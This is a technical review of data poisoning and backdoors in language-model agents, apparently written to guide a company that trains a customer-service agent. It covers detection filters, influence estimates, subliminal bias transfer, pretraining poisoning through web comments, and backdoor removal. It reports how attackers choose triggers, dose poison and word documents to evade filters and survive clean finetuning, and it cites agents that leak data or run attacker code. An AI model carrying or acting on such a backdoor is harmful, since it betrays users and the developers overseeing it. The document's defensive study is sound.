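An anomaly detector needs no definition of harm. It assumes that poisoned examples differ from clean ones in some measurable way, even if a reader can't see the difference. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, measure how each example would change the model. For every example they calculate the gradient at the model's output layer, which is a large table of proposed weight changes, and find its 16 strongest independent directions, with strengths σ₁ to σ₁₆. They then compute

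S = −(1 / log 16) Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆).

S is close to 0 if one direction accounts for nearly all the change, and is 1 if the change is spread evenly over all 16. Poisoned examples tend to score higher. According to the researchers, this is because the model has to learn both the ordinary task and the link between the trigger and the attacker's output from each poisoned example. The filter sets its threshold in the gap between the low scores and the high ones.

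The tests used a 7-billion-parameter model, four question-answering datasets and four kinds of attack, normally with 10 per cent of the examples poisoned. The filter caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and the backdoor never worked afterwards. It also discarded a fair number of clean examples. On one dataset, WebQA, the published scores imply that it discarded roughly four clean examples for every five poisoned ones. A rival method that groups similar gradients missed about 11 per cent of the poisoned examples on WebQA but kept nearly all the clean data, and the backdoor failed there too.

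These results are far better than those of the guardrails, but the attack was also easier to find because every poisoned answer ended with the same misleading sentence and link. The tests did not include agents. In a poisoned trace, the agent does dozens of normal things and one bad one, so the unusual part of the gradient may be much weaker. The filter takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so even if long traces took ten times as long, the shop could screen all 4,000 traces in about half an hour. Testing the filter on a copy of the dataset with some harmless poison added would take little effort.

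### Estimates of each example's influence

Influence functions estimate how a model's behaviour would change if the developer retrained it without a given example. In the classical version, the effect of giving more weight to training example z on the model's loss for a test input q is proportional to

−∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and H describes how the training loss curves around the finished weights. Nobody can invert H exactly for a model with billions of weights, so practical methods approximate it.

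To trace a leak back to poisoned training data, the shop must first catch its agent leaking data and identify the order note that triggered it. It can then rank its training traces by their influence on that leak. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested this kind of search on about 5,000 examples, 5 per cent of them poisoned. A method that uses the model's internal representations picked out the poisoned examples with almost 100 per cent precision. Gradient-based methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar.

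Before an incident, the shop has no such input. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which deals with models that summarise documents, avoids the need for one by measuring each training example's influence on how the model handles 1,000 clean documents. Examples with unusually large effects go to a second filter that examines their meaning. This makes sense for poison that biases every summary, but examples that plant a dormant backdoor might hardly affect how the model handles clean documents, and so might never reach the second filter.

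The estimates are also unreliable. *Under the Influence* (2026) found that the highest-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property the researchers were looking for. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting the examples. Attack success can also vary widely between training runs that differ only in their random seed, so an example's influence may vary too. *f-INE* (2025) builds this randomness into the estimate and tests the method on an instruction dataset with biased examples added.

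The shop should therefore use influence to investigate rather than to screen. A list of the 100 most influential traces can help even if it is inaccurate. If 60 of them came from one vendor that supplied a tenth of the data, the shop would know whose records to examine first. Attackers can also use influence functions. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* mentions a method called Infusion that uses them to choose which examples to corrupt.

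### When no single example looks wrong

The filters described so far mostly check for bad examples that stand out, either on their own or in comparison with others. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues created datasets whose poisoned examples apparently don't stand out. Training on them gives a model a liking for a person, country or religion that the training answers never mention. The researchers applied 11 defences to the data and then trained models on what was left. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target when asked for its favourite person, country or religion. Models trained on clean data named it close to 0% of the time.

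| Defence applied to the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% at random (a control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Remove unusual word frequencies | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| The same, compared with a clean version of the data | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Model judge that knows nothing of the attack | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Model judge told the attack and its target | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
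| Paraphrase every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Four anomaly detectors (lowest to highest result) | 50 to 72% | 64 to 82% | 49 to 76% | 30 to 36% |
| Classifier trained on the actual poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

The four anomaly detectors (activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forest) turn each example into a list of numbers and look for outliers or separate groups. The word-frequency filters and model judges flagged less than 6 per cent of the poisoned examples, about the same share as they flagged in clean data. But their basic versions caught all the poison in an ordinary backdoor dataset with an odd trigger word. A fully informed judge caught every example of two attacks that hid messages in answers to multiple-choice questions.

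Paraphrasing cut the effect on GPT-4.1 Mini by half or more for three of the four targets, although the effect grew for the fourth. It helped less on the larger GPT-4.1. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from the strongest defences marginal, which understates the paraphrasing results on GPT-4.1 Mini. Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so differences of ten points or so mean little.

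The attack also has limits. The main datasets were entirely poisoned, and the effect depends on the percentage of poison, so a vendor with a small share of the shop's data would have much less influence. The attack worked best with requests that allow many answers. With 5,000 such requests, the model named the target more than half the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for moderately open requests. The attack's strength also varied unpredictably across 30 public figures. A version with a trigger survived paraphrasing and the informed judge too, but half of its 50,000 examples were poisoned. The study covered opinions in short chat answers. It didn't test agents or check whether human readers would notice a pattern.

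The researchers conclude that developers should combine provenance records, checks on the dataset as a whole and audits of the finished model. Li and colleagues also support combining defences, because they found that a defence designed for one phase of finetuning rarely worked against attacks from another.

**Checking the whole dataset.** A reply appeared in September 2026. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, average over all the answers in a dataset instead of judging each one. They convert each answer a to a list of numbers φ(a) that represents its meaning, subtract the average for clean models' answers to the same request, and take the mean:

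Φ = mean over all examples of [φ(a) − mean φ(reference answers)].

They then look up the 20 terms whose meanings are closest to Φ. For a dataset with a hidden liking for Catholicism, the list might include "spirituality" and "religion". When the defender had a clean copy of the model that wrote the data, the terms pointed to the right topic 97 per cent of the time, and to a given wrong topic 7 per cent of the time. With other models as the reference, these rates were 57 and 11 per cent. The method often finds the general subject rather than the exact target, and it doesn't show whether the data favours or disfavours it.

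Averaging helps because each answer leans only slightly towards the target, and random variation in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. If only 2.5 per cent of the examples are poisoned, however, the average lean is 40 times weaker, and the shop would need 1,600 times as much data to detect it equally clearly. Jürß and Liò tested only fully poisoned datasets. The shop should therefore check each supplier's traces separately, since a bad supplier's own batch may be mostly poison.

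The same problem occurs with agents' traces. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to delete things too readily. They then collected its traces on tasks that gave no reason to delete anything, and discarded every trace that mentioned deletion. Students trained on the remaining traces still picked up the habit. On ambiguous tasks, they chose a destructive action first 35.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent for the untrained model and 6.9 per cent for students of a similar teacher without the habit. When they could investigate first and their actions took effect, 33.9 per cent of sessions ended with something destroyed, compared with 6.4 per cent for the untrained model. A model auditor checked 1,200 of the filtered traces and removed one.

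Results for the three student models in the first test ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 per cent, so the averages are rough. More encouragingly for the shop, student models did not inherit a habit that depended on a trigger, though the researchers think the teacher model may have learned the habit too weakly for a fair test.

In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) examined the common practice of cleaning traces by cutting out the bad steps and keeping the rest. Dixit trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 synthetic traces, some of which showed an agent interfering with other programs. In a test scenario, the model leaked confidential information 4.6 per cent of the time before this training, 24.9 per cent after training on the full traces, and 24.6 per cent after training on the traces with every harmful step removed. Training on traces that a model had written as harmless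 from the start gave a rate of 15.5 per cent, and training on a public tool-use dataset gave 7.3 per cent.

Dixit ran one model on one version of the scenario, and the edited traces may have differed from the harmless ones in other ways. Still, the result supports discarding a whole session when one step is bad. It also suggests that training on apparently harmless synthetic traces can have side effects, even when nobody intends harm.

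### Who can change the filter

Anyone who can edit a filter can influence training without writing any traces. Suppose 300 of the shop's traces involve a change of address, and the agent checks the customer's identity first in 240 of them. Someone then adds a rule that discards sessions above a certain length, to save computing time. Identity checks make sessions longer, so the rule removes 200 of the 240 traces with a check and only 10 of the 60 without one. The share of traces with a check falls from 80 to 44 per cent. All the remaining traces are genuine and successful, so a filter or reviewer looking at them one by one would find nothing wrong.

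Dang and colleagues also raise the possibility that their filter helped pass on the habit. It removed so many of the biased teacher's traces that the choice of surviving tasks may itself have carried the habit, which would make filtering "an attack surface rather than a defense". They couldn't confirm this, and the habit also passed to larger students when the filter kept most of the data. Still, the share of traces a filter rejects can be a useful warning sign. Theirs kept only 64, 245 and 127 of 400 traces from the three biased teachers, and at least 397 of 400 from the harmless ones. If a filter rejects most of one supplier's traces, the shop should be suspicious of the rest before training on them.

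Several people may be able to change what a filter does:

- An employee or intruder with access to the code can edit the rules, such as the list of permitted servers, or move a threshold.
- Whoever publishes the guardrail model could build in a backdoor that makes it approve certain traces. A hosted model can also change without the shop's knowledge.
- Whoever supplies the reference data decides what counts as normal. Some filters, including GradSentry, set their threshold from the data they are screening, which gives a large supplier some influence over it.

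The shop can review filter changes much as it reviews software changes. It should store the rules, thresholds, model version and instructions together, with a hash, and require a second person to approve any edit. Before approval, it should run the old and new versions on the same fixed set of traces. If the verdict changes on 60 of 4,000 traces, a person can read all 60. The reviewer should also compare the mix of actions before and after filtering. In the address example, a count of identity checks would reveal the problem immediately, but reading the discarded traces one by one might not, because each one really is long.

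Testing the filter on a set of known bad traces can show when it has weakened. If it normally rejects 45 of 50 and one day rejects 30, something has changed. The people who maintain the filter shouldn't be able to see or edit this set. The test will catch a general weakening, but not an exception that lets through traces containing one particular phrase. A reviewer can find such an exception in written rules but not in a guardrail model's weights, so the shop should pin the version of any guardrail it downloads and run a second one from a different developer. Each trace's provenance record should include the version of the filter that passed it, so that the shop can find the affected traces if it later discovers a bad change.

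The shop also needs to keep the traces it filters out for a while, because without them nobody can rerun an old filter or see what a new one removed. These traces also contain customers' details, so they need the same access controls and deletion dates as the traces it trains on.

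## Poison inherited from pretraining text or a downloaded model

The shop controls its own traces, tasks, labels and filters, but it didn't make the model it trains, and much of that model's pretraining text came from the public web. If that text or the downloaded weights carry a backdoor, the agent is compromised before the shop gathers any traces, and training on clean traces may not remove the backdoor.

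An attacker can publish poisoned text and hope that a developer uses it for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. An attacker can also put a backdoor in a finished model and publish that model for others to finetune.

### What each attacker controls and knows

| | Text on the public web | A published model |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | A tiny share of the pretraining text | The finetuning data, the training method and the final weights |
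| What the attacker needs to know | A harmful action that agents can take, and a likely trigger | The same, plus the tools and message formats that victims' agents use |
| What the attacker can't control | Whether crawlers and filters keep the text, and all later training | Who downloads the model, what they finetune it on and where they run it |
| Who is at risk | Users of every model trained on the text | Users of that model and of anything built on it |

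An attacker who publishes a model is in a much stronger position than one who plants text on the web. The publisher can poison the model as heavily as they like, test it, and release it only when the backdoor works. Most of the knowledge they need is public, because anyone can run a popular harness with their own model and read what the harness sends to it. An attacker who plants text on the web can't test the attack on the victim's model, but doesn't have to persuade anyone to download anything.

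### How much planted text reaches a training set

Developers discard most of what crawlers collect, so planted text has to survive several steps. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely text is to survive if it is planted in comment sections, where strangers can add to a page they don't own. To avoid spamming real sites, they simulated the comments on saved pages from Common Crawl, then ran the pages through the filters of Dolma 3, an open training set.

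They found comments on 3.4 per cent of about 182,000 pages. The software that turns a page into plain text kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments. Of the pages that still contained one, 5.5 per cent passed the filters for length, language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training set is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13 per cent.

The filters hardly distinguished planted comments from real ones, since pages with their original comments passed 7.2 per cent of the time. Online adverts also let strangers put text on other people's pages, but they were useless to an attacker because their text never appears in the crawler's copy.

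At a success rate of 0.13 per cent, an attacker would have to try about 1.9 million random pages to get 2,500 poisoned documents into the training set, or about 63,000 if they tried only pages with comments. Both figures are probably too low, because the simulation left out the spam filters and moderators that would remove many of the comments. Automated posting could still cover that many pages.

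### An agent with a backdoor from pretraining

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, traced the effects of poisoned pretraining text through to a working agent. They built three models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the Qwen3 design, and trained each from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of web text, of which 0.1 per cent was poisoned. In the most successful version of the attack, the poisoned text amounted to about 500,000 short documents.

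The researchers then turned each model into a command-line agent using only clean data. They finetuned it on about 144,000 examples, trained it on 9,369 preference pairs about safety, and finished with reinforcement learning on 200 tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could replace that program at any time, so the harm could change after training.

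The experiments tested two kinds of trigger. One was a family of file paths that a particular company's staff would naturally mention in their requests, so the attacker didn't need to plant anything after the agent went into service. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The agent attempted each triggered request 32 times, and the headline figures count a request as a success for the attacker if at least one attempt contained the malicious command.

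| Model size (parameters) | Natural trigger, any of 32 attempts | Natural trigger, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 32-attempt figure suits an attacker who will reach many users and needs to succeed with only one. The single-attempt figure is a better measure of the risk in any one session, and it is small for the rare string.

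In one run of the largest model, the rare string succeeded on 3.96 per cent of single attempts. If every request had been equally vulnerable, about 73 per cent of requests would have produced at least one success in 32 attempts, but only 20 per cent did. Some requests evidently triggered the backdoor repeatedly while most never did, so a tester learns more from trying many different requests than from repeating a few.

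Some of the ninefold difference in the table between natural triggers and rare strings may come from the requests used to test them. The requests with the natural trigger asked for help setting up a system, where downloading and running a program is plausible. The requests with the rare string were for unrelated chores, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing. Clean models never produced the attacker's command on either set, so the backdoor is real in both cases.

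The natural trigger worked about as well on file paths that appeared nowhere in the poisoned text as on those that did. The models had learned the general pattern, so a defender would gain little by blocking a list of known paths.

A developer would have seen no sign of the poisoning in ordinary use. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean one. On requests without the trigger, the finished agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts.

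Testing the model straight after pretraining would also have been unreliable. At that stage, the 1.7-billion-parameter model produced the command for only 2.9 per cent of requests with the natural trigger, compared with 55.9 per cent after clean finetuning. The base model had not yet learned to respond as an agent, and the developer's own finetuning taught it the format in which the backdoor could work.

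Hu and colleagues also tried less poison, using the rare string and the largest model. At a rate of 0.0005 per cent, or 2,500 documents, the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4 per cent of requests, and in 0.07 per cent of single attempts. It never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger. At 0.01 per cent, twenty times the dose, the 32-attempt figure was lower, at 0.8 per cent. The researchers trained only one model at each dose and attributed the reversal to chance, which seems right. The 1.4 per cent figure is therefore also uncertain, and is better read as a sign that the rate was above zero than as a measurement of it.

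The backdoor failed at every size tested with 250 documents, although 250 had been enough for the simpler gibberish backdoor. A specific command that must survive several rounds of later training seems to need more documents.

### Why statements outlasted sample dialogues

The poisoned documents behind the results above stated the link between trigger and action in ordinary prose, as a fact about how some system works. Hu and colleagues also tested the more obvious approach of writing each document as a sample dialogue in which an assistant sees the trigger and takes the action. At 4 billion parameters, the dialogues gave 3.2 per cent with the natural trigger and zero with the rare string.

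This is surprising because a dialogue looks much more like what the agent will eventually do. The researchers suggest that a dialogue teaches a way of responding, which clean finetuning overwrites with thousands of better responses in similar situations. A statement teaches something closer to a belief. Clean finetuning shows the agent how to use its tools but never contradicts that belief, so the agent can still draw on it when choosing an action.

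The explanation fits earlier work in which models acted on facts they had only read about, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because the two sets of documents also differed in how varied they were, and none of the dialogues used the finished agent's message format. Graf and colleagues found some evidence against it when they poisoned models to favour one brand over a rival. In the largest models, text without dialogue labels lost its effect after clean finetuning, while labelled dialogues kept a little of theirs. However, the unlabelled text was still a question followed by an answer, so it wasn't quite the same as a plain statement.

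The result is bad for defenders whichever explanation is right. A filter can fairly easily find documents laid out as conversations between a user and an assistant, but prose that describes a computer system is harder to detect because it looks like millions of other web pages.

### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

Hu and colleagues conclude that attack success rises with model size in every configuration, and expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. The rise in the main experiment is large. With the natural trigger, the lowest success rate among the three runs at 4 billion parameters (87.9 per cent) was above the highest at 1.7 billion (83.5 per cent). But results for the smaller sizes overlapped, and three sizes can't establish a trend that would have to hold over another two or three orders of magnitude.

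The paper's own additional runs also fail to follow the trend. In these, the researchers gave each model an amount of text suited to its size and added 50,000 poisoned documents for the rare string:

| Model size (parameters) | Pretraining text | Poison rate | Any of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.025% | 20.8% |
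| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The middle model was by far the most vulnerable. Perhaps the falling poison rate cancelled out the effect of size, or perhaps 20.8 per cent was a fluke, since each row is a single run. Models of the same size averaged only 4.0 per cent in the main experiment, even with ten times as many poisoned documents. The results vary so much that it is hard to tell how model size affects vulnerability.

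Size was also not the only thing that changed in the main experiment. All three models read the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest, so the small models were much further along in their training relative to their capacity. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, give a reason to think this matters. They studied general damage from corrupted text and not backdoors, and found that the damage Δ, measured as the proportional increase in a model's prediction error on clean text, roughly follows

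Δ ≈ C εᵃ,

where ε is the poison rate. Both C and a were higher for larger models, but both also drifted as training continued. Moreover, they work against each other. A higher C means more damage at any given rate, while a higher a means that the damage shrinks faster as the rate falls. A larger model could therefore suffer more than a small one at a high poison rate and less at a low one.

Results differ on how model size affects the amount of poisoned behaviour that survives clean finetuning. In the brand experiment by Graf and colleagues, poison at a rate of 0.1 per cent moved models of all sizes about 20 percentage points towards the attacker's brand. After clean finetuning, the smallest model (65 million parameters) kept about 40 per cent of that shift, and the two largest (709 million and 1.3 billion) kept less than 15 per cent. Each score is based on 20 test questions for each of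 three pairs of brands, so the differences between individual models are unreliable, but larger models generally kept less of the shift, which is the reverse of the result for the command-line agents.

The two studies planted different kinds of poison. A mild preference for a brand affects answers to many ordinary questions, so clean finetuning has many opportunities to correct it. A command tied to a trigger affects almost none of the responses that clean data trains. If this explains their different results, larger models might be better both at losing the preference and at retaining the command, but nobody has tested both kinds of poison on the same models.

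Frontier developers also train on far more than 144,000 examples and 200 tasks after pretraining, and often add an intermediate stage on high-quality text. Hu and colleagues say the effect of such a stage is unknown. The evidence supports the claim that a developer shouldn't count on size for protection, which is weaker than the claim Hu and colleagues make.

### Finetuning a model that already has a backdoor

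Boisvert and colleagues tested whether a developer who downloads a poisoned model can remove the poison with enough clean finetuning. They played both the attacker and the developer. As the attacker, they poisoned a customer-service agent at a rate of 50 per cent and a web agent at 25 per cent. These rates are many times higher than needed to plant the backdoors, but an attacker who publishes a model has no reason to keep the rate low.

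Acting as the developer, the researchers then finetuned both agents on clean data. The customer-service agent, which had learned its backdoor on retail tasks, got 70 examples of airline customer service plus general tool-use examples, for a total of 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000. The web agent got a clean version of the dataset the attacker had poisoned, which should have been close to the best remedy available. Attack success stayed above 90 per cent in customer service and at 100 per cent on the web. Task success rose at first, so the developer would have seen an agent learning its new job.

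Finetuning only a small set of add-on weights, which takes less compute, did no better. The attack still succeeded 100 per cent of the time after training on 500 or 1,000 clean examples.

The clean training was rather gentle. In customer service, it used one-tenth of the learning rate that had planted the backdoor, and two passes over the data instead of five. The clean data also never showed the agent what to do when it saw the trigger, so little in it countered the backdoor. It is also unclear whether a backdoor planted with lighter poisoning would have survived. Before any clean finetuning, a 7-billion-parameter agent poisoned at 5 per cent on retail tasks leaked data in 82 per cent of airline tasks, compared with 98 per cent for one poisoned at 50 per cent. A 3-billion-parameter agent poisoned at 5 per cent leaked data in only 1 per cent. Heavy poisoning seems to make a backdoor carry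 over better to tasks the attacker never saw, and the agents that the developer's clean data failed to repair were heavily poisoned.

Coding agents are vulnerable to the same attack. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and Northeastern University, reported attack success rates of up to 96.2 per cent on code repositories absent from the training data. The poisoned model also beat the clean version on one of two ordinary coding benchmarks, which would give people a reason to download it.

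An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor in a model without training it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how someone could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons. The technique, called Lazarus, makes the agent execute the attacker's command when a trigger appears (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Because an attacker could tamper with someone else's clean model this way with little effort, a familiar model name on an unfamiliar account deserves suspicion.

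### Choosing and verifying the source of a model

The shop should download its base model from the original developer's account, name the exact version, and compare the file's hash with one that the developer publishes somewhere else. These steps take almost no effort and expose tampered copies, even those with a single edited neuron.

It doesn't help against a dishonest developer, or an honest one who unknowingly trained on poisoned data. Syros and colleagues point out that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded model is free of backdoors. The shop therefore has to rely partly on who the publisher is and what they would lose by cheating. An anonymous publisher's version of a well-known model, "improved for retail", may save the shop weeks of work, but that publisher had complete control over the weights. If the shop needs the improvement, it would be safer to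 do its own finetuning on the original model.

The shop downloads its teacher, judge and guardrail models too. They can all influence what the agent learns, so each needs the same checks. The shop should also record which model it started from, because a later warning about that model will apply to every agent built on it.

Switching to another reputable developer gives limited protection against poisoned web text, because even unrelated developers may well have trained on the same poisoned page. Common Crawl supplies 97 per cent of the documents available in Dolma 3 and all of those in two other popular open collections, according to Graf and colleagues.

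### Provenance and filtering of pretraining text

Only the company that pretrains a model can clean the training text. For each document, it should record the web address, the crawl date and, where possible, who could write on the page. If someone later discovers a poisoned document, these records make it possible to find others from the same source and work out which models were trained on them. The shop can favour developers that publish this information. If the dataset is fully open, the shop can also search the text itself. However, openness also allows attackers to run the published filters on their own text before planting it.

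Searching for poison one document at a time is unlikely to be enough. A filter that caught 99.5 per cent of the 500,000 poisoned documents in the main experiment would leave 2,500, which still had some effect. Some developers use a model to rewrite web pages into cleaner text before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed clumsy poison such as gibberish, but about two-thirds of the false claims came through with their meaning intact.

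Filtering can also reduce general damage by less than it reduces poison. Halder and colleagues measured values of the exponent a in the formula for Δ that weren't whole numbers. In the simplest theory, a should be 2, because a little poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and near the best weights the error grows with the square of that movement. Removing nine-tenths of the poison would then cut the damage a hundredfold. In a simplified model where rare examples carry much of the useful information, Halder and colleagues derive an exponent of 2 − 2/q when data is very plentiful and q/(q + 2) when it is scarcer, where a smaller q means more extreme examples. For q = 4, these exponents are 1.5 and 0.67, so removing nine-tenths of the poison would cut the damage about 32-fold when data is very plentiful and less than fivefold when it is scarcer.

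**Filtering by source** avoids having to recognise poison at all. Graf and colleagues suggest three versions:

- The software that extracts text from a page could remove comments, or hold them to a stricter standard than the article above them.
- The developer could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.
- It could compare copies of a page from different dates and treat newly added comments as riskier.

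Removing comments would affect only the 3.4 per cent of pages that have them, but the developer would lose some useful discussion, such as a reader's correction to faulty instructions. None of these measures stops an attacker who owns a website or buys an expired domain. A developer could cap how much text it takes from any one site, or prefer sites with a long history, but its training data would then cover a narrower range of the web. Developers of models for less common languages have the hardest choice, because they have less text to spare and an attacker needs less poison to make up a noticeable share of it.

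Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post and removing repetitive comments. They already have their own reasons to do this.

### Testing a model before adoption

The shop should test a candidate model both before and after a trial round of finetuning, since clean finetuning can make a dormant backdoor work. The tests should run in a sealed copy of the shop's systems, while the harness records every attempted call to an outside server. They should use realistic product names, file paths and order notes, which give the shop a good chance of including a natural trigger. The backdoor in the largest model worked on 50.9 per cent of single attempts, so five requests containing the trigger would expose it about 97 per cent of the time.

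A planted string is much harder to find because the shop doesn't know it, and without it no number of requests will help. Even if the shop included the right string, it would need about 165 different requests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the backdoor that worked on 1.8 per cent of attempts at least once, and about 4,300 for the one that worked on 0.07 per cent. Methods that try to recover a trigger from the model itself are a separate kind of audit.

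The test harness should match the one used in deployment, including its full list of tools. Syros and colleagues built a backdoor that worked only when the harness offered one particular tool. Their 9-billion-parameter model carried out the attack in 95 per cent of triggered trials with that tool present and in none without it. A team that tested its agent with fewer tools, to save time or for safety, could miss such a backdoor.

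It also helps to give the same tasks to a second model with a different training history and compare the two models' actions. If one contacts a server that the other never does, a person should find out why. The comparison is weaker if both models were trained on the same web text, and the shop has to repeat the comparison whenever it changes its base model.

Hu and colleagues conclude that monitoring an agent's actions is more practical than guaranteeing clean pretraining data, because the agent has to issue the harmful command whatever the trigger was. So the shop should keep enforcing its harness's list of permitted servers, even for a model that has passed every test.

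## Whether later training and model audits remove a backdoor

Later training and model audits have both worked against backdoors in some experiments, but neither is reliable enough to replace checks on the training data. A developer might still prefer them, because checking every trace, task, label and downloaded model takes a lot of work. With later training, the developer keeps training the finished model on safe data until any backdoor fades, though this can also make a backdoor stronger. With an audit, the developer examines the weights and rejects the model if something looks wrong.

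### Why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

If no observation in the new finetuning data contains the trigger, the agent gets no examples of what it should do when the trigger appears. Clean training may still weaken the backdoor by accident, because normal and malicious behaviour depend on the same weights. In the tests of downloaded models, attack success stayed above 90 per cent after finetuning on thousands of clean examples.

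Reinforcement learning has the same gap. Boisvert and colleagues had poisoned the shop's customer-service agent at a rate of 5 per cent. They then trained it further with GRPO on 200 retail tasks that did not contain the trigger, and rewarded it only for completing the task.

| Stage of training | Task success rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.4% | 99.7% |
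| After one pass over the tasks | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| After two passes | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| After three passes | 45.3% | 99.6% |

Penalising leaks would probably not have removed the backdoor, although the researchers blame the outcome-only reward. Without the trigger, the agent would probably not have leaked during training, leaving nothing to penalise. To remove this backdoor with rewards, the shop would need the trigger in its training tasks and a check that detects the leak.

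A developer that doesn't know the trigger could try to provoke bad behaviour in other ways and train the model to stop, but this adversarial training can backfire. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which it made backdoors harder to detect. A variant called latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its input, so it can work without the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites tests in which this variant improved backdoor removal.

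### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

*Backdoor Collapse*, by Lin, Yu and colleagues, proposes another way to remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. The developer plants its own backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. The paper reports that the planted backdoor and the unknown one end up close together in the model's internal representations, so training away the first may also remove the second.

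Huang and colleagues tested this idea on their agents with backdoors triggered by the user's location, language and similar circumstances. They built the agents from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and poisoned half of the attacker's training examples. In each poisoned example, the agent also announced that it had noticed the trigger, which let the researchers measure recognition separately from the action.

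They then finetuned each model to add the defender's backdoor, with a different trigger and a different action. In 15 of 115 experiments, the defender's backdoor failed to take hold. The attacker's backdoor had one of four outcomes in the other 100:

| Outcome | State of the attacker's backdoor | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | The action occurs in under 5% of triggered tests, and the agent mostly stops announcing the trigger | 56 |
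| Rerouting | The agent still announces the trigger but almost never performs the attacker's action | 19 |
| Partial survival | The action still occurs, but in fewer than half of triggered tests | 10 |
| Persistence | The action occurs in at least half of triggered tests | 15 |

The attacker's trigger set off the defender's action at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 cases, so "rerouting" describes only some of the results. In the other 11, the agent mostly recognised the trigger but took neither the attacker's action nor the defender's. If the defender chose a harmless action, such as a fixed greeting, full rerouting might be useful, because an unexpected greeting would reveal the attacker's trigger. This is untested, because the experiments used harmful actions for both sides.

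Huang and colleagues found few reliable predictors of what happened to the backdoor. Neither the kind of task nor the choice between training all the weights and training a small set of add-on weights made a clear difference. But when both triggers were of the same kind, such as two locations, the attacker's backdoor never persisted, and full takeovers were more common (6 of 10 rerouted cases, against 2 of 9 with different kinds of trigger).

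The researchers suggest that the defender's finetuning overwrites a link that the two backdoors share. But they gave all triggers of one kind the same announcement, and a real attacker has no reason to include an announcement, so the pattern may be weaker outside the experiment. The shop would also have to guess which kind of trigger the attacker chose.

Whether a backdoor survives may also depend on which teacher produced the poisoned traces. Huang and colleagues took five of the backdoors that had survived best and rebuilt them with traces from a different teacher. The old and new versions worked equally well at first, but the defender's finetuning removed four of the five new ones. The researchers had picked these five because they survived, so some might also have disappeared on a second attempt with the original teacher.

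Attackers can make a backdoor more likely to survive by planting several at once. In models with two to four backdoors, the defender's finetuning erased the attacker's backdoor in only 28 of 78 tests (36 per cent). Most of the additional backdoors that survived were rerouted or partial.

To remove the known backdoor, the defender next finetunes the agent on traces in which the defender's own trigger appears and the agent behaves properly. After this, the agent took the attacker's action less than 5 per cent of the time in 35 of 40 tests. This held in 21 of the 22 tests where the agent was taught to ignore the defender's trigger and carry on with the task, and in 14 of the 18 where it was taught to announce the trigger and refuse the planted instruction. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the tests over-represented backdoors that had not fully persisted through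 the previous step. Task success fell by about four percentage points when the agent learned to ignore the trigger, which the shop might accept.

A model can stop performing a backdoor's harmful action but still recognise the trigger. Agents that had learned to refuse still announced the defender's trigger every time. One cleaned model behaved normally but still had traces of the attacker's trigger in its middle layers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes a similar result in models that switch language after a fixed trigger. Some of their internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the response. It is unknown whether further training could reconnect a trigger that the model still recognises to a harmful action.

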